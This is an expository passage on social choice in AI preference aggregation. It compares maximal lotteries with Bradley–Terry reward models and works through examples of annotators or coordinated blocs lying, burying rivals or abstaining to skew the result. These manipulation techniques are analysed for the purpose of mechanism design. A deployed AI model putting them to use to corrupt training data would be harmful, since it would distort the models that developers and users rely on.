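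An annotator who values her second choice at less than halfway may want to replace it with a lottery when it is the Condorcet winner. If she values it at more than halfway, she may want to turn a cycle into a certain win for it, as in the earlier example of three annotators whose rankings form a cycle. Only an annotator exactly at the halfway point has neither motive.

With four or more responses, an annotator's second choice and second-to-last choice are different responses, so they can't both be worth exactly halfway between her best and worst. Lederer proves that there is a cycle she wants to break if her second choice is worth more than halfway, and a Condorcet winner she wants to undermine if her second-to-last choice is worth less than halfway. At least one of these conditions holds for every utility function. The theorem covers every rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever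 one exists, for groups of five, seven, or at least nine annotators. It assumes that the same spacing of utilities can occur with any ranking of the responses.

### Is PC a good model of annotators?

Brandt and colleagues interpret PC as a way to minimize regret, since an annotator chooses the lottery that is less likely to leave her wishing she had the other's result. They acknowledge that PC is demanding to apply, because comparing two lotteries means multiplying their probabilities. This difficulty and the possibility of cyclic preferences matter little when there is a Condorcet winner, because the annotator is then comparing a lottery with a certain response. She only has to ask whether the lottery is more likely to return something better or something worse, and Brandt and colleagues show that preferences restricted to such comparisons are never cyclic.

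PC also has a theoretical advantage. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt showing that, within a broad class of preferences over lotteries, only PC allows a form of collective choice that avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem. This explains why theorists who study maximal lotteries favor PC, but it isn't evidence that annotators' preferences follow it.

The more serious objection is that PC ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. Hoang regards PC as risk-neutral in a certain sense and suggests that real voters may be more cautious, in which case a Condorcet winner would be even safer. This is plausible for a typical annotator, who may not care much about the result. But PC poorly describes the annotators most likely to consider lying, who care a great deal about one response and see little difference between the others.

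The way developers use the lottery also makes expected utility more relevant. An election draws one winner, and a voter may reasonably ask how likely she is to regret it, but a language model trained toward a maximal lottery draws a new response each time a user sends the prompt. An annotator who cares about what all these users read will weight the share of users who get each response by how good or bad she thinks it is. This amounts to maximizing expected utility, and a narrow Condorcet winner is then safe only if she likes it well enough compared with the responses around it.

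## A coordinated bloc of annotators

One annotator who compares lotteries by PC cannot profitably lie when there is a Condorcet winner, but several annotators who coordinate sometimes can. Suppose five annotators compare four responses, and the first three agree to move x to the bottom of their rankings:

| Annotator | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, x, c | a, b, c, x |
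| 2 | b, c, x, a | b, c, a, x |
| 3 | c, a, x, b | c, a, b, x |
| 4 | x, a, b, c | x, a, b, c |
| 5 | x, c, b, a | x, c, b, a |

If everyone is honest, x beats each of the other responses by 3 to 2, so the maximal lottery returns x for certain. After the lie, x loses to each of them by 3 to 2. Among the other three, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, also by 3 to 2, so the lottery gives each of them a probability of 1/3. Each liar ranks two of these three above x, so she now has a 2/3 chance of a response she likes better than x and a 1/3 chance of one she likes less. Under PC, she prefers this to getting x for certain. All the margins are 1, so the margin-size and direction-only versions give the same result.

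### An exchange of favors

Each liar reverses only her comparison between x and her last choice. Annotator 1 helps c beat x, although she likes c least. In return, annotator 2 helps annotator 1's favorite, a, and annotator 3 helps annotator 1's second choice, b.

If annotator 1 lies alone, the lottery gives 1/3 each to b, x and c, and she is as likely to get something worse than x as something better. If annotators 1 and 2 both lie, the lottery is uniform over a, b and c, and annotator 3 benefits without lying. But annotator 2 then gains by going back to her honest ranking while annotator 1 still lies, because x replaces a, her last choice, in the lottery. When all three lie, none of them gains by going back to honesty alone, because the other two still produce the same lottery.

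Whether the members gain in expected utility depends on how much they like x. If annotator 1 values a at 1, b at u, x at v and c at 0, she gains when v is below (1 + u)/3. She always gains if v is at most 1/2 and never gains if v is 2/3 or more. Annotators who all see x as a good compromise have no reason to join the bloc.

### Why no rule can stop every bloc

Hoang proves that every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner is open to some bloc of this kind. The proof uses seven reported rankings of four responses:

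- x, y, z, w
- z, x, y, w
- x, w, y, z
- y, w, z, x (two annotators)
- z, w, x, y (two annotators)

These reports contain no Condorcet winner, but they could be the result of lies told by different people. In each of the following cases, the honest rankings have a Condorcet winner, and the rule must meet a condition to keep the lie from paying:

| Reports that are false | Honest rankings behind them | Honest winner | Condition on the lottery |
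|---|---|---|---|
| both z, w, x, y | z, w, y, x | y | p(z) + p(w) ≤ p(x) |
| x, w, y, z | x, w, z, y | z | p(x) + p(w) ≤ p(y) |
| both y, w, z, x | y, x, w, z | x | p(y) ≤ p(w) + p(z) |
| x, y, z, w and z, x, y, w | x, y, w, z and z, x, w, y | w | p(x) + p(y) ≤ p(z) or p(x) + p(z) ≤ p(y) |

The conditions in the first three rows combine to give p(x) + p(w) ≤ p(y) ≤ p(w) + p(z) ≤ p(x). This forces p(w) to be zero and the other three probabilities to be 1/3 each. But then both liars in the last row have a 2/3 chance of something they prefer to w, so they gain.

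The direction-only lottery is uniform over x, y and z for these reports, so it fails in the last row. The margin-size lottery gives x a probability of 1/7 and y and z 3/7 each, so it fails in the first row. In that row, two annotators who both rank the options z, w, y, x swap their last two choices. The swap replaces a certain outcome of y with a lottery that returns z, their favorite, three times as often as x, their last choice.

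Like a single liar, a bloc can't profit by replacing one Condorcet winner with another, because at least one member must honestly prefer the old winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* proves a much more negative result for when the reports can include a case where every response loses to another. Only dictatorships then resist all blocs, provided that every response can win for certain under some reports. The paper counts a bloc as successful if every member would gain under some utility function that fits her ranking. By this definition, blocs can manipulate the rule that picks an annotator at random and returns her favorite, although no single liar can. With two annotators, one ranking c, a, b and the other b, a, c, both may prefer a for certain to a coin toss between b and c, and they can get a by both reporting it as their favorite.

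### How large the bloc must be

As with a single liar, only members who prefer x to a response y can raise y's margin over x by lying, because the others already support y. A bloc that wants to bring down x therefore needs members who will misreport in favor of responses they like less than x.

This puts a lower limit on the size of a successful bloc, by an extension of the argument for a single liar. Suppose x honestly beats every other response by at least m, and the bloc's lies lead the margin-size version to return a lottery q instead:

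- Under honest reports, the expected margin of x over q is at least m · (1 − q(x)).
- Under the false reports it is at most zero, because q is maximal. The bloc must therefore have lowered it by at least m · (1 − q(x)).
- A member can lower it only through responses she ranks below x, and each comparison she reverses changes a margin by 2. If q returns something worse than x for her with probability w, she lowers the expected margin by at most 2w.
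- If she gains under PC, w is less than half of 1 − q(x), so she lowers the expected margin by less than 1 − q(x).

A bloc whose members all gain must therefore have more than m members. In a bloc of m or fewer, any gain for one member comes with a loss for another. When m is 1, this limit can't be raised, since two annotators both gain by lying in the opening example.

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the responses, and x wins every comparison by at least 550 to 450. Then m is 100, and a bloc needs at least 101 members before all of them can gain. A bloc of fewer than 50 can't change the outcome, because x still beats every other response.

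The same reasoning gives a stronger result for stochastic dominance (SD). Under SD, a lottery improves on the certainty of x only if it never returns anything worse than x. If every member of a bloc gains in this sense, w is zero for all of them, so the bloc can't weaken x against the new lottery. A bloc of any size therefore can't replace a Condorcet winner with something that all its members prefer under SD. This also holds for the direction-only version.

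The limit of m members, however, does not hold for the direction-only version. Nine annotators are enough for a counterexample:

| Annotators | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, a, x, b, c |
| 2 | z, b, x, c, a |
| 3 | z, c, x, a, b |
| 4 and 5 | x, z, a, b, c |
| 6 | x, z, c, b, a |
| 7 | x, c, b, a, z |
| 8 | a, b, c, x, z |
| 9 | c, b, a, x, z |

Here x beats every other response by 6 to 3, so m is 3. If annotators 1, 2 and 3 move x to the bottom, it loses to a, b and c by 5 to 4 but still beats z by 6 to 3. The two versions then return these lotteries:

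| Version | x | z | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Margin size | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

Each liar ranks z and one of a, b and c above x. Under the direction-only version, she gets something better than x with probability 4/9 and something worse with probability 2/9, so all three liars gain. Under the margin-size version, each probability is 2/7. The direction-only version gives the liars' narrow wins over x as much weight as the larger majority for x over z.

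### When opinions lie along a line

Blocs have less room to trade favors when disagreement has a single dimension. Suppose the responses lie on a line, perhaps from the most cautious to the most direct, and annotators' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each annotator has a favorite response and likes the others less the farther they are from it on either side. With an odd number of annotators, the median annotator's favorite response is then the Condorcet winner.

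Hoang proves that with the direction-only version, no bloc can then make all its members better off under PC. The result also covers single-crossing preferences, where the annotators can be ordered so that, for any two responses, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other.

A short argument proves the single-peaked case. Let x be the Condorcet winner. An annotator whose favorite lies to the right of x prefers x to everything on the left, so she gains only if the new lottery returns responses on the right more often than responses on the left. An annotator on the left needs the opposite, so all members of a successful bloc must be on the same side, say the right. The annotators whose favorite is x or lies to its left are then all honest. They form a majority and prefer x to everything on the right, so x still beats every response on the right, and only responses on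 the left can beat it. A direction-only maximal lottery returns responses that beat x at least as often as responses that lose to x. It therefore returns responses on the left at least as often as responses on the right, and the bloc doesn't gain.

The liars may submit any rankings, including ones that don't fit the line, and the developer doesn't need to know where the responses fall on it. Hoang contrasts this with earlier rules for such preferences, which select the median but require an agreed line and forbid reports inconsistent with it.

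The margin-size version lacks this protection. Suppose three annotators rank z, x, y, two rank x, y, z, and four rank y, x, z. These rankings fit a line with x in the middle, and x beats y by 1 and z by 3, so x wins. If the four who rank y first report y, z, x instead, z beats x by 5, while x still beats y by 1 and y still beats z by 3. The lottery then gives 5/9 to y, 3/9 to x and 1/9 to z, so the four are five times as likely to get their favorite as their last choice. The direction-only version would give each response 1/3, which is no better for them than x under PC.

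A single dimension is a strong assumption for preference data. It may suit responses that differ mainly in political slant or caution, but if annotators also disagree about accuracy, tone and length, their rankings could easily fail to fit any single dimension.

### Twenty liars among a thousand

When there is no Condorcet winner, a bloc doesn't need an exchange of favors, since its members can all tell the same lie. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare three responses, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and each majority is 550 to 450. All margins are 100, so the honest lottery is uniform. A bloc of 20 annotators with the same ranking could produce the following lotteries under the margin-size version:

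| Bloc's honest ranking | Bloc's report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | honest | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| a, c, b | a, b, c | 41.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| b, c, a | c, b, a | 23.1% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| b, c, a | c, a, b | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

In the second row, the bloc buries c, which raises the margin of b over c from 100 to 140. The probability of a rises by 7.8 percentage points to 140/340. This increase is slightly less than 20 times what a single liar could achieve, because each lie adds to the total of the margins, so the next lie has a smaller effect.

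As with a single liar, burying c has the same effect as letting the bloc choose the response with some probability. For k liars and honest margins that add up to S, that probability is 2k/(S + 2k). Here the bloc is 2% of the annotators, and the probability is 40/340, or about 12%. If each margin were 20 instead of 100, it would be 40%.

Every lie in the table makes the bloc's members better off under SD. But opposing blocs can cancel each other out. If 20 annotators who rank a, c, b bury c while 20 who rank b, c, a swap their top two, the margin of b over c returns to 100 and the lottery is uniform again.

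Under the direction-only version, none of these lies changes anything. A bloc would need at least 51 members to reverse one of the majorities.

### What no bloc can achieve

The only protection that holds for blocs of any size, with or without a Condorcet winner, uses the sure-thing comparison (ST). Aziz and colleagues prove that no annotator can lie to get a lottery she prefers under ST, and note that the result extends to groups whose members all want to gain. For the result to hold when several lotteries are maximal, the rule must choose one with the largest possible support and always choose the same one from the same set.

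To see why, suppose a bloc did succeed. Call the responses that only the honest lottery can return "dropped", those that only the new lottery can return "added", and the rest "shared". Under ST, the shared responses keep their probabilities, and every member ranks added above shared above dropped. The proof, in condensed form, compares these groups, weighting each response by its probability:

1. Every member already supports the added responses against the other two groups, and the shared responses against the dropped ones. Lying can therefore only weaken the added responses and strengthen the dropped ones in comparisons between groups.
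2. After the lie, the added responses break even against the new lottery, because they belong to its support. Their comparisons with one another cancel, so they break even against the shared responses. By step 1, they did at least as well before the lie.
3. Before the lie, however, the added responses lost to the honest lottery, because they were outside its support. Since they didn't lose to the shared responses, they must have lost to the dropped ones.
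4. The same reasoning with the two lotteries exchanged shows that after the lie, the dropped responses lose to the added ones.

The lie would therefore have turned a loss for the added responses into a win over the dropped ones, which step 1 rules out.

The theorem rules out moving the outcome to a completely different set of responses only if every member of the bloc ranks every new response above every old one. Aziz and colleagues' conclusion that such attempts are futile is therefore too broad. The bloc in the opening example moves the outcome from x to a lottery over a, b and c, and all its members gain under PC. The theorem also doesn't restrict the lies in the 1,000-annotator example, because those change the probabilities of shared responses, which leaves the lotteries incomparable under ST.

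A much stronger guarantee is hard to get, at least when annotators can report ties. In *On the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2014) consider bilinear dominance, a test slightly less cautious than ST. Under this test, an annotator prefers lottery p to lottery q if p(x) · q(y) is at least p(y) · q(x) whenever the annotator prefers x to y, with at least one strict inequality. They prove that no rule can resist all blocs under this test if the rule treats all annotators alike, treats all responses alike, and never returns a response when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

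In an example with three annotators who only sort responses into good and bad, two can gain by misreporting together under maximal lotteries. The first annotator likes a and b, the second likes a and c, and the third likes b and c. Every pair of responses ties, so every lottery is maximal, and a rule that treats the responses alike picks each with probability 1/3. Each annotator then has a 2/3 chance of getting a response she likes. If the first two both report that they like only a, it beats b and c by 2 to 1, and they are certain to get a response they like. If only the first does this, a and c tie and both beat b. An even split between a and c then lowers her chance of getting a response she likes to 1/2, so she needs the second annotator to misreport too.

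Letting annotators narrow down the options one after another in random order doesn't remove the problem. Brandt (2016) notes in *On the Tradeoff Between Efficiency and Strategyproofness* that this rule, like maximal lotteries, resists blocs under ST but not under SD.

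## An annotator who considers abstaining

An annotator who would never report a false ranking may still abstain if she expects a better result without her ranking. Under some voting rules she would be right. In 1983 Fishburn and Steven Brams found this problem in the single transferable vote, a widely used election method, and named it the no-show paradox.

Brandl and colleagues argue in their 2015 paper that abstention is a more serious problem than lying. A beneficial lie can be hard to find, but an annotator who knows the other reports only has to compute the result with and without her own. Many people also consider lying immoral but abstaining acceptable.

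### The paradox under deterministic rules

The maximin rule selects the response whose worst defeat is smallest. Suppose six annotators have these rankings:

- a, b, d, c (one annotator)
- b, d, c, a (two annotators)
- c, a, b, d (two annotators)
- d, c, a, b (one annotator)

The worst defeat of b is by 2, against a, and the worst defeat of c is by 2, against d. Both a and d have a defeat by 4. If the developer breaks the tie alphabetically, b wins. Suppose a seventh annotator joins and honestly reports a, b, c, d. Her vote increases b's defeat by a to 3 and reduces c's defeat by d to 1. It also makes c lose to b by 1, but c's worst defeat is now the smallest, so c wins. She prefers b to c, so she would have done better to abstain. Breaking the tie in favor of c doesn't help, because an annotator who ranks d, c, b, a would then make b win by joining.

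This example comes from *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016). *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (Hervé Moulin, 1988) proves that every deterministic rule that selects Condorcet winners, not just maximin, has this problem when there are at least 4 responses and 25 annotators. With three responses, maximin with alphabetical tie-breaking avoids it.

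Brandt, Geist and Peters used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, to lower the number of annotators needed for the paradox to 12. For four responses and up to 11 annotators, the solver found a rule that avoids the paradox, written as a table with 1,204,215 entries. The paper also contains a proof for 17 annotators that is easier to follow because it only adds annotators. It starts with ten annotators, of whom two, three, three and two hold the four rankings above, respectively. Suppose a rule selects every Condorcet winner and nobody ever gains by abstaining.

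1. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this set of ten rankings unchanged. We can therefore assume that the rule selects a or b, since the argument for c or d is the mirror image.
2. Add two annotators who rank a, b, c, d. The rule must still select a or b, or one of them would have done better to abstain.
3. If it now selects a, add three annotators who rank a, c, b, d. Their favorite already wins, so it must keep winning. But c now beats every other response by 1, so the rule has to select c.
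4. If it selects b instead, add five annotators who rank b, a, c, d. Again their favorite must keep winning, but a is now the Condorcet winner.

Both cases end in a contradiction. A maximal lottery avoids this contradiction because it doesn't have to choose between a and b after step 2. It selects a with probability 1/6, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/2. The three annotators in step 3 replace this lottery with c for certain, which they prefer under PC because the lottery was more likely to return something worse than c (1/3) than something better (1/6). The five in step 4 replace it with a for certain, which they also prefer under PC because the lottery was more likely to return something worse than a (1/2) than something better (1/3).

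### Why abstaining doesn't pay under PC

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that, under maximal lotteries, no annotator can get a lottery she prefers under PC by abstaining, and no group can gain in total by abstaining.

To make "in total" precise, define an annotator's net gain from lottery p over lottery q as the probability that a draw from p is better for her than a draw from q, minus the probability that it is worse. She prefers p under PC when this number is positive. Let p be the lottery when everyone takes part and q the lottery when a group S abstains. The proof has four steps:

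1. The net gains of all annotators from p over q add up to the expected majority margin of p over q, since each annotator's comparison counts as 1 or −1 in both.
2. The total for S is therefore the margin of p over q among all annotators, minus the same margin among those who stay.
3. Subtracting the margin of p over q is the same as adding the margin of q over p. The total for S is thus the margin of p over q among all annotators, plus the margin of q over p among those who stay.
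4. The first of these is at least zero because p is maximal for all annotators. The second is at least zero because q is maximal for those who stay.

The group's total net gain from taking part is therefore never negative. If S has only one member, this result is participation under PC. It doesn't depend on how the developer chooses when several lotteries are maximal.

The fourth annotator in the opening example shows that the result can be tight. If she abstains, several lotteries are maximal, and a gets probability t, which is at least 1/2. Her net gain from taking part is (4t − 2)/5, which is zero if the developer picks the even split (t = 1/2) and positive otherwise.

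For a group, the theorem concerns the sum, so some members may still wish the whole group had abstained. If three members prefer a to b, and one member and the only outsider prefer b to a, then a wins 3 to 2 when the group participates. The member who prefers b is worse off, because b would have won if the group had abstained. But the members can't *all* gain by abstaining together, under either PC or stochastic dominance (SD).

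The first step of the proof needs margins that add up over annotators. It fails if the developer divides each margin by the number of comparisons of that pair and some pairs have more comparisons than others. It also fails for the direction-only version. Brandl and colleagues' 2015 paper proves that with four or more responses, every rule that uses only the direction of majorities violates even weak SD-participation, unless it sometimes returns a response when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The direction-only maximal lottery never returns such a response, so some annotator can gain by abstaining. The paper's proof uses an annotator who is indifferent between two responses.

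### Why the proof doesn't cover lies

The same four steps show why a group can gain in total by lying but not by abstaining. If the group S lies, the new lottery q is maximal for the honest annotators and the false reports together. In step 4, the margin of q over p among the honest annotators can then be negative, as long as the false reports make up for it. The group's total gain can be up to the amount its false reports add to the margin of q over p. If the group abstains, it makes no false reports, so this amount is zero.

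The bloc of three lied by moving x to the bottom of its rankings. This replaced x with an even lottery over a, b and c, and gave each member a net gain of 1/3. If the three had abstained instead, x would still have won, because both remaining annotators ranked it first.

Instead of lying or abstaining entirely, annotators of preference data can skip individual pairs. The theorem doesn't cover this, because the annotator's other comparisons still count. Suppose the fourth annotator in the opening example skips only the comparison of b with c. The margin of b over c falls from 3 to 2, and the lottery becomes 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. She likes a least, so she is better off under SD, even though everything she reported is true. A developer who lets annotators skip pairs therefore gives up part of the protection against strategic abstention.

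### The converse

Participation, the property that no group can gain in total by abstaining, nearly characterizes maximal lotteries. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove that a rule with this property must return maximal lotteries if it also selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and is homogeneous, meaning that replacing every annotator with the same number of copies doesn't change the result.

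The proof constructs, for any other rule, a group of annotators who would gain by abstaining. Suppose a rule returns a lottery p that isn't maximal, so some response x beats p by an expected margin c > 0. Take k copies of the electorate, for which the rule still returns p. For each of these annotators, add an opponent with the reverse ranking, then add one more annotator who ranks x first. The opponents cancel all the original margins, so x is the Condorcet winner and the rule must select it. The change from p to x loses the opponents k · c in total, while the last annotator gains at most 1. If k is large enough, the added annotators as a group would have done better to abstain.

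We can try this on a simple rule that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every response the same probability. In the opening example, b beats the uniform lottery by an expected margin of 2/3, since it beats c by 3 and loses to a by 1. With two copies of the five annotators, the ten opponents lose 4/3 in total when b becomes certain, while the extra annotator, who ranks b first, gains only 2/3.

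This rule satisfies a weaker condition, that no group can make all its members better off under SD by abstaining. The characterization therefore depends on adding up gains and losses within a group, and someone who thinks such sums mean little has less reason to accept it. But the theorem doesn't specifically need Condorcet-consistency. In an earlier, 2015 version of the paper, Brandl and colleagues replace it with the conditions that every response must win for certain under some reports and that adding two annotators with opposite rankings must not change the result.

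### When taking part changes nothing

Participation guarantees that an annotator doesn't lose by taking part, but she may not gain either. If x beats every other response by at least 2, a new annotator can't change the outcome, even if she ranks x last. Maximal lotteries therefore fail strict participation, the PC version of very strong participation, under which an annotator gains by taking part whenever a gain is possible. An annotator who can't change the outcome, and cares only about the outcome, has no reason to take part if judging the responses takes any effort.

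Brandt and colleagues, in their paper on incentives under PC, show that fixing this has a high price. With four or more responses, no rule satisfies strict PC-participation if it treats all annotators alike, treats all responses alike, and is PC-efficient. A rule is PC-efficient if it never returns a lottery when another would be better under PC for some annotators and worse for none. The proof starts with ten annotators:

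| Annotators | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | a first, then b, c and d in each of the six possible orders |
| 7 and 8 | b, a, c, d and b, a, d, c |
| 9 and 10 | c, a, b, d and c, a, d, b |

Since b and c have symmetric positions, they must get the same probability. Any such lottery other than a for certain is inefficient, because the first six annotators prefer a, and for each of the other four, the lottery is at least as likely to return something worse than a as something better. The rule must therefore select a.

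An eleventh annotator joins, with the ranking d, a, b, c. Strict participation requires her to gain, so the new lottery must be more likely to return d than b and c combined. Then a twelfth joins, with the ranking d, a, c, b. The positions of b, c and d are now symmetric, so all three must get the same probability, and as before, efficiency requires that probability to be zero. The rule selects a again. But the twelfth annotator also ranks d first and a second, so she preferred the previous lottery to a and loses by joining.

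A maximal lottery selects response a before and after each newcomer joins. Brandt and colleagues conclude that maximal lotteries satisfy as much participation as PC-efficiency allows. With only three responses the conflict disappears, and they construct a rule that has all the required properties.

### When abstaining pays for an annotator with intense preferences

An annotator who maximizes expected utility can lose by taking part, even though she can't lose under PC. Suppose six annotators compare x, a and b. Two rank them x, a, b, two rank them a, b, x, and two rank them b, x, a. Then x beats a, a beats b and b beats x, each by a margin of 2, so the maximal lottery is uniform.

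A seventh annotator ranks the responses a, x, b. If she takes part, x beats a by 1, a beats b by 3, and b beats x by 1. The lottery then picks x with probability 3/5 and a and b with probability 1/5 each. Her support for a over b makes x, her second choice, more likely.

Her net gain under PC is zero. If her utility is 1 for a, u for x and 0 for b, her expected utility is (1 + u)/3 if she abstains and (1 + 3u)/5 if she takes part. Abstaining is better if u is below 1/2, meaning that her utility for x is closer to her utility for b than for a. At u = 0.1, taking part lowers her expected utility from about 0.37 to 0.26.

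If she is willing to lie, however, she has no reason to abstain. By reporting the ranking a, b, x, she gets a and x with probability 3/7 each and b with probability 1/7, which is better than abstaining for every utility function that fits her true ranking. Abstention is therefore mainly a concern with annotators who have strong preferences and are reluctant to lie. The effect of participating, like that of lying, shrinks as margins grow. If each of the three margins had been 100 instead of 2, her participation would have raised the probability of x only from 33.3% to 33.8%.

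No other rule that selects Condorcet winners can prevent all such cases, because it would have to satisfy strong SD-participation. Brandt, Geist and Peters prove that this is impossible with at least 4 responses and 12 annotators, the same numbers as for deterministic rules. Their proof for 17 annotators carries over almost word for word. Under strong SD-participation, the best response the lottery can return never gets worse for an annotator when she joins. Replacing "the rule selects a" with "a has positive probability" in each step therefore leads to the same contradictions.

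### Rules that do better on participation

Developers who give up Condorcet winners can get strong SD-participation. One way is to choose with equal probability among the responses with the highest Borda score, the number of comparisons a response wins. Brandl and colleagues' 2015 paper proves this. For the main step, suppose y is among the winners after an annotator joins and w was among them before. Since y had no more points than w before and has no fewer now, she must have given y at least as many points as w. She therefore likes every new winner at least as much as every old one.

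The same paper proves that random serial dictatorship, in which annotators narrow down the responses one after another in random order, satisfies very strong participation. If nobody reports a tie, this rule returns the favorite of a randomly chosen annotator. An annotator who joins has some chance of going first, so joining raises the probability that her favorite is chosen, unless that was already certain.

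All three rules return the uniform lottery for the six annotators above, but they respond differently when the seventh, who ranks a, x, b, joins:

| Rule | a | x | b | Participation under SD | Selects every Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | weak | yes |
| Even choice among Borda winners | 1 | 0 | 0 | strong | no |
| Random serial dictatorship | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | very strong | no |

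An annotator who considers abstaining gains most under the Borda rule, but that rule is easy to manipulate by lying. Random serial dictatorship is safe from a single liar, but it protects groups less well than maximal lotteries do. Suppose three annotators have the favorites a, b and c and all rank m second, while a fourth ranks m first. If everyone takes part, random serial dictatorship gives each response probability 1/4. If the first three abstain, m is certain, and all three prefer this under PC, because the lottery was twice as likely to return a response they rank below m as one they rank above it. A maximal lottery selects m in either case, since m beats each rival by 3 to 1.

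When annotators can report ties, a group can even gain under SD by abstaining from random serial dictatorship. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four annotators:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and d | b | c |
| 2 | b and c | a | d |
| 3 | a and c | b | d |
| 4 | b and d | a | c |

When all four annotators take part, a and b get probability 1/3 each and c and d get 1/6 each. If the first two abstain, a and b get 1/2 each. Each abstainer still has a 1/2 chance of getting one of their best responses and no longer risks getting their worst.

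Ties also make the probabilities under random serial dictatorship very hard to compute. Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, shows that the maximal recursive rule satisfies very strong SD-participation and is fast to compute. Unlike maximal lotteries, both rules can, when there are ties, return a lottery that could be improved under SD for some annotators without making any others worse off.

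## The same annotators under a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback in effect uses the Borda rule, which is vulnerable to lying. When developers sample all pairs equally often and fit a reward model to the results, the model ranks the responses by Borda score. An annotator who can't gain by lying under a maximal lottery may therefore gain by lying under a reward model.

### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

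A reward model gives each response x a number r(x), its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two rewards into a prediction. The probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers choose the rewards that make the reported comparisons as likely as possible. In practice they minimize the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

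When r(x) rises slightly, the log-probability of each comparison that x won rises at the rate 1 − σ(r(x) − r(y)), and the log-probability of each comparison that x lost falls at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)). Added up over all of x's comparisons, the net rate is the number x won minus the number the formula predicts it would win. At the optimum this rate is zero for every response, so predicted wins equal observed wins.

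Now suppose every pair has the same number of comparisons, and x has a higher reward than z. Then the formula gives x a better chance than z of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating z. So x has more predicted wins than z, and therefore more observed wins. By the same reasoning, responses with equal rewards have equal numbers of wins. The number of observed wins is the Borda score, so the rewards rank the responses in Borda order.

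In the opening example, two annotators rank the responses a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. The Borda scores are 6 for b, 5 for a and 4 for c, and the fitted rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The formula predicts that b wins 2.84 of its five comparisons with a and 3.16 of its five with c, but b actually won 2 and 4. The matching preserves b's total of 6 wins but not the majority for a over b, because no set of rewards can represent a cycle.

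Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality of predicted and observed wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Several others later rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the Borda result to language models. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but isn't visible to the reward model, such as who made the comparison. They prove that with unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and unrestricted rewards, the fitted rewards aggregate over hidden context by Borda score.

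Their proof also covers the case where some responses win every comparison with the rest. The plain method then has no finite optimum, because the fit keeps improving as the rewards of those responses grow. Developers can fix this by adding a penalty of strength λ on the squared rewards. The observed wins of x then equal its predicted wins plus λ · r(x). Both terms rise with the reward, so ranking responses by reward still gives the Borda order.

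Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators may have an incentive to misreport. They base this on the Borda rule's known vulnerability to misreporting, citing the philosopher Michael Dummett, and don't work through an example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting preference data is a mechanism design problem, in which developers have to choose sampling and aggregation rules with strategic annotators in mind.

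### When the rewards don't follow Borda scores

The most common reason is uneven sampling. Suppose the five annotators in the cycle compare a with b and a with c, but never b with c. Then a beats b by 3 to 2 and c beats a by 3 to 2, so the fitted rewards put c first, a second and b last. This is the reverse of the Borda order, because the training data don't include the preference of four of the five annotators for b over c.

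Uneven sampling is harmless if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, because the rewards then follow a weighted Borda score, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. But the number of comparisons per pair often doesn't fit this pattern in practice. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. They assume that every pair gets the same number of votes, but report that pairs on Arena, the best-known leaderboard, typically have anywhere from tens to hundreds.

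Developers can also change the rule by cleaning the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the labels for each pair with the majority's label before fitting the reward model. The rewards then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Unlike Borda, this rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

A third exception comes from the reward model itself. The proof lets every response have its own reward, but a real model computes all rewards from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in a response's features. For some sets of annotators, the fitted model ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers, which Borda never does. This can happen because the parameters are fitted to all comparisons together, and getting a unanimous pair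 wrong may improve the predictions for many others. Shared parameters also let a lie about one pair affect responses the annotator never saw. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic labeler can then ruin the result for everyone else.

Finally, the argument holds only if the prediction curve rises everywhere. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a curve that may have flat stretches. Two responses with different rewards can then have the same predicted wins, and the paper recommends ranking by the predicted Borda count instead of the reward.

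### Burying a rival under Borda

In the simplest case, with equal sampling and unrestricted rewards, burying can succeed where it fails under a maximal lottery. Suppose three annotators rank four responses x, a, b, c, and two rank them a, x, b, c. If everyone is honest, x has 13 points, a has 12, b has 5 and c has 0, so x gets the highest reward.

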